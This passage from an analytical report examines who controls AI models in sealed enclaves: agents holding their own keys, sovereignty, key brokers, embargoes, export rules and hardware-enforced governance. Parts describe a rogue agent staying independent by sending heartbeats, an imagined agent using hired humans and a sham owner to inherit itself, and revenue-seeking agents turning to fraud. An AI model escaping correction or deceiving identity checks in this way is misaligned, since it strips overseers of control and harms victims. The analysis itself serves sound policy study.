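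For recovery, the agent regularly sends a sign of life to the blockchain. If it stops for longer than a set time, a nominated person can take control. Antoine presents this as an answer to an agent that goes rogue and wastes its money, but by his description the nominee can't step in until the signals stop, so a rogue agent that kept sending them would remain independent.

The mechanism can also fail if the hospital is both the host and the nominee, because it could unplug the agent, wait for the deadline to pass and take over. A nominee with no access to the machine would protect the agent better.

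ERC-8181 recommends a TEE but does not require one, and it labels agents without one as dependent on trust. In December 2025, an agent called Kieran recorded a fingerprint of its own memory on a test network. The proposal's first author, Kieran Cyan, appears to be the same AI. The formal proposal opened on GitHub in March 2026, and the related proposal *ERC-8269* still listed it as a draft in June.

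Other standards leave a person in charge. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026) describes ERC-8226, also a draft, which lets a person set an agent's spending limit and expiry date, and freeze it. It also describes ERC-8196, for a wallet that acts only with proof that the action follows the owner's policy. These standards would suit a hospital that wanted its agent to order supplies but not to own them.

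### Agents that outlive their owners

An agent with its own wallet could keep trading after its owner died, because nothing on a blockchain records the death. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral". In a work of speculative design, they wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then used language models to help attack it.

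Criminals could exploit a registry of deaths by bribing witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or by killing an owner to trigger the inheritance. Stricter checks required the notaries and courts that blockchains were supposed to replace. In the last round, the agent hired people to pass identity checks on its behalf and used a sham human owner to inherit itself.

These attacks are imagined, so they show how such a rule could fail but not how likely it is to fail. Hu and Fangting also say that an agent never dies but only goes bankrupt, and that anyone can revive it by adding money. But money would not restore a key lost with its TEE, or a commercial model the supplier had retired.

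In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine people who want an agent to outlive them. After a verified death, the agent would receive money and memories and carry out the person's will, and no relative or court could change its instructions. Visitors to their website can draft and rehearse such a will, but the researchers never activate one. One participant wanted the agent to go on retouching their photos forever. Another wanted it to bless their grandchildren each year at Qingming, a Chinese festival for honouring the dead, and to pay for its computing with cryptocurrency the grandchildren sent.

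The argument for such an agent is that human executors can disobey. Hu and Long give the example of Franz Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod refused. But the example is at least as good an argument for an executor who can change their mind, because Brod's refusal is why people can read *The Trial*.

### Should an AI control its own container?

The best practical argument for letting an AI hold its own keys is that this protects against whoever runs the system. Suppose a hospital offers nurses an agent that receives complaints about managers. If an administrator can read its memory, few nurses will use it. If only the program has the key, and its public code sends complaints only to an outside investigator, nurses have a reason to trust it. This also protects against censorship, because an operator who doesn't have the agent's password can't be forced to rewrite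 its posts.

But the nurses only need the agent to keep secrets. The hospital could retain the ability to switch it off without being able to read it, and this would still provide most of the protection from abuse.

The moral argument is that if an AI can be harmed, an owner who can copy, rewind or edit it at will has a great deal of power to harm it. Cyan and Ruderman describe agents that remember, form relationships and produce original work as potential persons, and they want a record that would expose tampering with an agent's memory. Qu and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that current language models are self-conscious, and assume that they are not. That leaves open whether an AI can be harmed, particularly since a being might be able to suffer without being self-conscious.

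Even if an AI can be harmed, holding its own key might not make it safe. A sealed container would hide mistreatment or distress from anyone who wanted to help. An agent that had to earn its running costs would also depend on its customers to keep running.

One argument against letting an AI hold its own keys is that somebody has to be able to correct it when attackers plant a false memory or it misunderstands its task. An agent can also cause harm by doing what it was built to do. Qu and colleagues warn that one built to maximise revenue might find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. Training it to respect the law would reduce this risk, but they don't expect such training to eliminate it.

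A victim would then need someone to compensate them. Qu and colleagues suggest giving agents a limited legal status under which people could sue an agent and courts could require it to carry insurance, while those who deployed it or profited from it would stay liable. Otherwise, a company could use the agent to avoid liability. Courts would also struggle to seize money whose only key is inside a TEE, unless its issuer could freeze it, as the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can.

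For the hospital's agent, these objections outweigh the benefits, because a mistake could injure a patient and the hospital would be responsible. If evidence emerged that such agents could suffer, independent guardians could address part of the moral concern. Editing or copying the agent's memory would require the guardians' consent, but the hospital could still pause the agent immediately. The container would keep the agent's encrypted state so the agent could resume if the pause proved to be a mistake.

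## Does a sealed container give a customer or a country control over its AI?

Unless the hospital's agent holds its own keys, a person or organisation has to hold them, and may be in another country. The servers for the diagnostic model are in the hospital's own building, but the model's builder is abroad and decides whether those servers get the key.

The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), which is non-binding and intended to guide EU legislation, defines digital sovereignty partly as having "final decision-making authority" over one's own processes. The definition covers both hardware and software. A hospital that owns all its servers can still have little of this authority over the model running on them.

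### Who can stop, inspect, update or move the model

In the first three rows of the table, one party controls both the model's decryption key and the policy for releasing it. The chip maker holds the root key that every attestation depends on.

| Key holder | Stop | Inspect | Update | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | The builder refuses the key | Only with software the builder approves | The builder decides | The builder decides which machines qualify |
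| Hospital | Only the hospital can | The hospital can read everything, including the weights | The hospital decides, but may need the builder to write the update | The hospital decides |
| Hospital's government | The government refuses the key | The government, or an inspector it appoints | The government decides, but may need the builder to write the update | The government decides which machines qualify |
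| Chip maker (root key) | It revokes the machine's certificate, and the machine fails its next check | Only by signing false evidence to obtain the model's key | It can update the chip's firmware, but not the model | Only by signing false evidence for another machine |

A hospital that runs its own servers can switch them off no matter who holds the keys, which is a safeguard. When a cloud company runs the servers, it can shut down its customer's machine at any time, and the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, treats this as a threat.

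The builder would probably reject the arrangement in the second row, because the hospital could read the weights and only a contract would stop it from copying them. In the third row, the same risk comes from the government, which could pass the weights to a domestic competitor.

As a compromise, an independent custodian in the hospital's country could keep the key in a tamper-resistant device and release it only to approved software on approved machines. A threshold key could prevent any one party from changing those rules. The contract would list the permitted reasons for refusing a renewal, such as 90 days of unpaid bills or a proven safety fault. The hospital would then have a dependable service without seeing the weights, but the builder would have to give up the power to stop the model at will.

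### How the builder's lock becomes a remote off switch

A builder can use the renewals that enforce a licence to enforce an embargo too. Pogorelec notes that the Weight Custody Manifest lets a builder withdraw access if conditions change. If the builder's government orders it to stop serving foreign hospitals, the builder can stop issuing renewals, and each hospital's model will stop when its current renewal expires, without anyone having to enter the hospital.

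The hospital can negotiate how quickly this happens. After the US order of June 2026, access to Fable 5 began to return in less than a month. A hospital with a month of stored licences could have kept a sealed model running through a suspension that long, while one that sent its scans to the builder's online service would have lost the model as soon as the builder complied.

A container that needs the key only at start-up, with no renewals, would keep running through an embargo until something forced a restart, such as a power cut or a security patch. The hospital would then have a reason to leave its servers unpatched, which is risky because they process patient records.

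### Four kinds of control

"Control" can mean control over the hospital's data, the continuity of the service, the model's behaviour or the hardware. Suppliers of "sovereign" AI usually offer some mix of local hosting, customer-held keys and a local key broker, each of which provides only part of that control.

| Measure | Data | Continued service | Model's behaviour | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
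| Local hosting | Good, if the hospital restricts the container's network connections | Survives a broken link abroad, but not a refused key | None | The hospital has the machine and its power switch |
| Customer-held keys to patient records | Good for stored records, weaker while the model is using them | None | None | None |
| Local key broker | Little by itself | Good, if the broker can renew without permission from abroad | It can block an update, but can't write one | It can choose which chips to accept, but relies on their makers' certificates |

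Customer-held keys give limited control, because they usually protect the customer's data and have no effect on the supplier's lock. ANSSI also warns that a customer who brings their own key to a cloud service must still trust the cloud company to use it properly. A key device that checks the TEE's attestation itself before releasing anything would be better, but ANSSI knew of no such device in October 2025.

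A key held outside the cloud is still useful. If the hospital rented its servers and then left the provider, it could withhold the key and make any records left on the provider's disks unreadable. The cloud criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) require external key management, or something equivalent, for rented infrastructure, according to arc42's summary, *C3A*.

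A separate broker adds another way for the service to fail. ANSSI points out that the whole system stops if the cloud, the key provider or the link between them fails. If the hospital's servers, the broker and the link each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, a model that needed all three at every moment would be unavailable for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 for the servers alone. The model needs the broker only for restarts and renewals, so licences that outlast a typical outage would avoid most of the extra downtime.

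Control also depends on who can give orders to the broker's operator. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, observes that attestation and key release protect confidentiality and integrity but don't determine who has legal authority over the workload. A broker in the capital of the hospital's country might belong to a company whose parent is in the builder's country. The builder's government could then order the parent to stop the renewals, unless local law or the way the keys were split prevented it.

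None of the three measures lets the hospital change what the model does. If the builder lowered the threshold for reporting a tumour, a hospital with a say over updates could refuse the new version, but it couldn't set its own threshold. To do that, it would need a contract that left that setting outside the measured software, or a model it could retrain.

#### Controlling what leaves the machine

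If the model is an agent, the hospital could instead control which of its actions take effect. *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* (Das, 2026) proposes separating where a computer does the work from who authorises the result to take effect. A machine abroad could prepare an email or a data transfer, but a checkpoint would block it unless it had a valid authorisation for that particular action, destination and purpose. The hospital could issue those authorisations even if it rented all its computers from a foreign company.

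The proposal is an individual's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in September 2026 and due to expire on 14 March 2027. It has no status as a standard, and the organisation says such drafts may be cited only as "work in progress".

The idea resembles Airlock's gatekeeper and also requires every route out of the machine to pass through a checkpoint. Das acknowledges that one unguarded route would defeat it. It also can't keep the model running, because the power to block actions doesn't let an authority make a foreign supplier perform them.

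### Trusting a foreign chip maker

A hospital with a local custodian, a local broker and its own servers still depends on American companies for its chips, with processors from Intel or AMD and GPUs usually from NVIDIA. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, says that in practice, shutting out the machine's operator means trusting the hardware supplier. *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026), the slides for a July 2026 talk, gives this dependence as an example of how European sovereignty is "broken".

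The root of trust lets a chip maker, or a government that can compel it, refuse to vouch for a genuine machine or vouch for a false one. A local broker could limit the power to refuse. If it had saved the certificates and reference measurements for the hospital's existing servers, it could keep checking their evidence without contacting the maker. But it would miss any genuine warning that someone had stolen a key, and new servers would still need new certificates.

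The second power is harder to limit. A national authority could vouch for each approved machine, as organisations do in TEE Anchor. This would keep out false machines elsewhere, but the authority still wouldn't know whether the maker had kept a copy of an approved chip's private key. ANSSI notes that chip makers assume in their security claims that the manufacturer and supply chain are uncompromised, and explicitly exclude attacks by states that can coerce suppliers.

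The European Commission wants to reduce this dependence by building up local suppliers. *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle* (Adshead, 2026) reports on its package covering chips, cloud services and energy. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* describes a proposal that would let public buyers favour hardware designed or made in the EU. But a European chip would help the hospital only if it had a TEE, could run the model at a reasonable speed, and had the builder's approval.

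### What European agencies say about confidential computing

ANSSI recommends switching on confidential virtual machines where available, as an extra layer of defence. But it says the technology can't protect data from targeted attacks by a hostile administrator, and is not enough by itself to meet the requirements for protection from non-European law in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, France's cloud security standard. It advises customers who distrust their cloud company to choose another one or use dedicated machines in a building they control.

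The hospital in the example already follows this advice. Its patient records are safe from a foreign cloud company because it doesn't use one. The warning about hostile administrators matters more to the builder, because the customer controls the building where its weights are kept.

Dedicated machines also let a customer verify more of the code. On the public clouds that ANSSI examined, customers could not verify all the code inside a confidential virtual machine, because the cloud company supplied some of the start-up software and often didn't let them review it. On its own servers, the hospital could work with the builder to verify the whole start-up sequence, although ANSSI says this takes expert engineers.

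Two other agencies do not treat encryption as a full substitute for choosing who operates the service. In *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), the conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) disputes the general marketing claim that the technology keeps data secret even from the cloud operator. It adds that suppliers use the same name for different things, from encrypting memory to merely restricting access to it. In *Cloud*, the French data regulator (CNIL) recommends a provider subject only to European law for large health databases and other very sensitive data.

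heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* reports that criteria published by Germany's BSI in April 2026 require a cloud to keep working after it is cut off from its non-European operator, with no loss of availability or confidentiality. The provider must rehearse the separation at least once a year and record the result. The criteria are voluntary unless a law or a tender requires them. BSI's vice president, Thomas Caspers, cautioned that such services can't run completely decoupled, though the English translation doesn't make clear whether he meant for years at a stretch or for years to come.

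CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, considers the criteria too lenient. It says they offer no protection from US laws and cement the dependence on large technology companies, according to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*. CISPE's members compete with those companies, but the complaint reflects a real limit of the test. A service can pass a disconnection drill even if the company that owns it has to obey foreign orders during normal operation.

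The hospital could run its own version of the drill by blocking all traffic to the builder, the chip makers and any foreign broker for two weeks, restarting the servers, and checking whether the model still worked. A container with a key broker abroad and no stored licences would fail at the restart, even in a cloud that had passed BSI's test.

### Exporting a model without handing over its weights

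The lock lets the builder sell to customers who won't send their data abroad. Jang argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that it would also help protect American models in foreign data centres, where local employees or governments might try to steal the weights. The hospital's government might want its courts to be able to order access to the container, but the builder would regard such an order as an attack.

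The builder can't offer this protection on every chip. Jang compared the main AI chips in about early 2026, using public documents and a conversation with a Google representative:

| Chip | Protection for a model on the chip |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | A TEE in the GPU itself |
| AMD Instinct | No TEE in the GPU, but an encrypted link to one in an AMD processor |
| Google TPU | Checks on start-up software, but no confidential mode |
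| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation by Amazon's server system and a software check before the model is decrypted, but no equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode |

A builder that wants a TEE in the AI chip itself therefore has to require NVIDIA's chips. This conflicts with another aim of France and Germany, which is to let buyers change supplier and technology within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. If the hospital bought cheaper chips from another supplier, it might lose access to its model.

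Even NVIDIA's chips may not be secure enough for a builder with very dangerous models. In 2024, RAND recommended that TEEs running such models protect against physical attacks, and Jang notes that RAND found current GPUs didn't. By early 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, had published guidance on TEEs in processors but none for AI chips.

#### American policy

The US government wants other countries to buy complete American AI systems. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exporting chips, models, applications and technical standards together to countries that join an American-led alliance. An executive order then called for companies to propose these packages, which must include measures to secure the models. Jang, who recommended confidential computing to the Commerce Department in December 2025, says the programme lacks specific guidance on hardware security.

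Such a package would be convenient for the hospital because one supplier would be responsible for making everything work together. It would also place the model, the key broker, the cloud and the chips under one government's export laws. An embargo by that government could stop renewals, chip updates and repairs at once.

#### China's draft rules

In October 2026 China drafted export controls on deploying restricted models abroad, so a Chinese builder may soon need permission to ship a sealed model. The effect of such controls on the hospital would depend on their details. Suppose a country required a licence to install a listed model on foreign machines, but not to answer foreign customers' queries online, and exempted models already public.

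If the diagnostic model were on the list, the builder would need a licence to install it on the hospital's servers, even though nobody there could read the weights. The builder could avoid the restriction by keeping the model in China and answering queries online, but the hospital's rules forbid sending records abroad. An open model that was already public would raise neither problem. These hypothetical controls would make the sealed container harder to export than either online access, which gives the customer less control, or an open model, which gives it more.

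### Open weights as an alternative

With open weights, the hospital can download the model and run it for as long as it has working computers, because no builder can refuse a renewal. The hospital can also examine the model, retrain it on its own scans and move it to another site without permission, so it controls how the model behaves as well as whether it keeps running.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that this is one of the few realistic ways for countries that can't train large models to build national AI capacity. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Gomes also argues that restricting open models pushes users towards foreign online services or unsupervised tools without making anyone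 much safer.

The evidence for this last step is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions on chips and online services, but not how many would turn to something more dangerous if a builder kept its weights private.

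Gomes also argues that restricting downloads misses the main weakness, because attackers can remove safeguards from closed models through online fine-tuning services. Attackers can do this, but a company can screen the training data its customers submit or close the service, and it can do neither with weights on someone else's computer. A builder of a sealed model can leave fine-tuning out of the container.

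A model that only reads scans poses little danger from misuse. Open weights would serve the hospital better if an open model were accurate enough, but the hospital would have to find somebody to test and maintain it. Responsibility can also shift, because under the EU's revised product liability rules, as Gomes explains them, a company that substantially modifies an AI product and markets it counts as its manufacturer.

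A hospital that prefers a sealed model could still keep an open one as a backup and test it in advance on its own patients' scans. If the builder withdrew the key to the sealed model, the hospital would still have a model to use, though a worse one.

### Rules enforced by the chip

Gomes proposes distributing the model freely and addressing the risks of open weights with safeguards in the hardware that runs it. The main example is FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), in which a tamper-resistant enclosure protects the AI chip and a second processor that checks whether the chip's use complies with agreed rules. The second processor could prove that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing the model or its data. The rules could change over time, and either the chip's owner or a group of states could have the power to set them.

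Gomes proposes three rules to begin with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only as approved instances, so nobody can make unauthorised copies.
3. Chips check in with an authority at regular intervals, and those that miss a check-in lose some of their capability but don't shut down.

The second rule conflicts with the case for open weights. A country that downloaded a very capable model would need approval to run each copy on chips that enforced the rule, so a different key holder would control whether it could use the model on those chips. The rule would have no effect on older chips. Gomes accepts that many of these will stay in use for years, but argues that the rule would cover more chips as owners replaced them.

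The second rule would not apply to the hospital's diagnostic model, which is too small, but the third could affect the chips it runs on. If the authority rejected the hospital's check-ins, the hospital's scans might take longer to process, whether the model was open or sealed. FlexHEG would replace a builder that can stop one model with an authority that can slow every model on the machine.

Gomes discusses several earlier criticisms of this kind of control. Vipra warned in 2024 that governments could use it to monitor or shut down computing they found inconvenient, and that its uses would probably expand over time. Heim argued that year that a remote off switch could deter even allied countries from buying the chips. Sastry and colleagues, who see promise in governing computing power, said it could also help entrench authoritarian regimes.

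In response, Gomes would require that several parties approve any restriction, that every action be recorded in a log open to independent audit, that the rules expire unless renewed, and that civil society groups have a formal role. Regional bodies, such as the African Union or ASEAN, could run their own verification authorities so that richer countries don't do all the checking.

These safeguards address Vipra's concern better than Heim's. An audit log would expose a government that blocked a foreign hospital for political reasons, and requiring several signatures might prevent the block. But a country that feared being outvoted would still have a reason to buy chips without the mechanism. Gomes also describes advanced AI chips as essentially dependent on NVIDIA for design and Taiwan's TSMC for production, so even if many states shared authority over the rules, those two companies would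 still design and make the hardware that enforced them.
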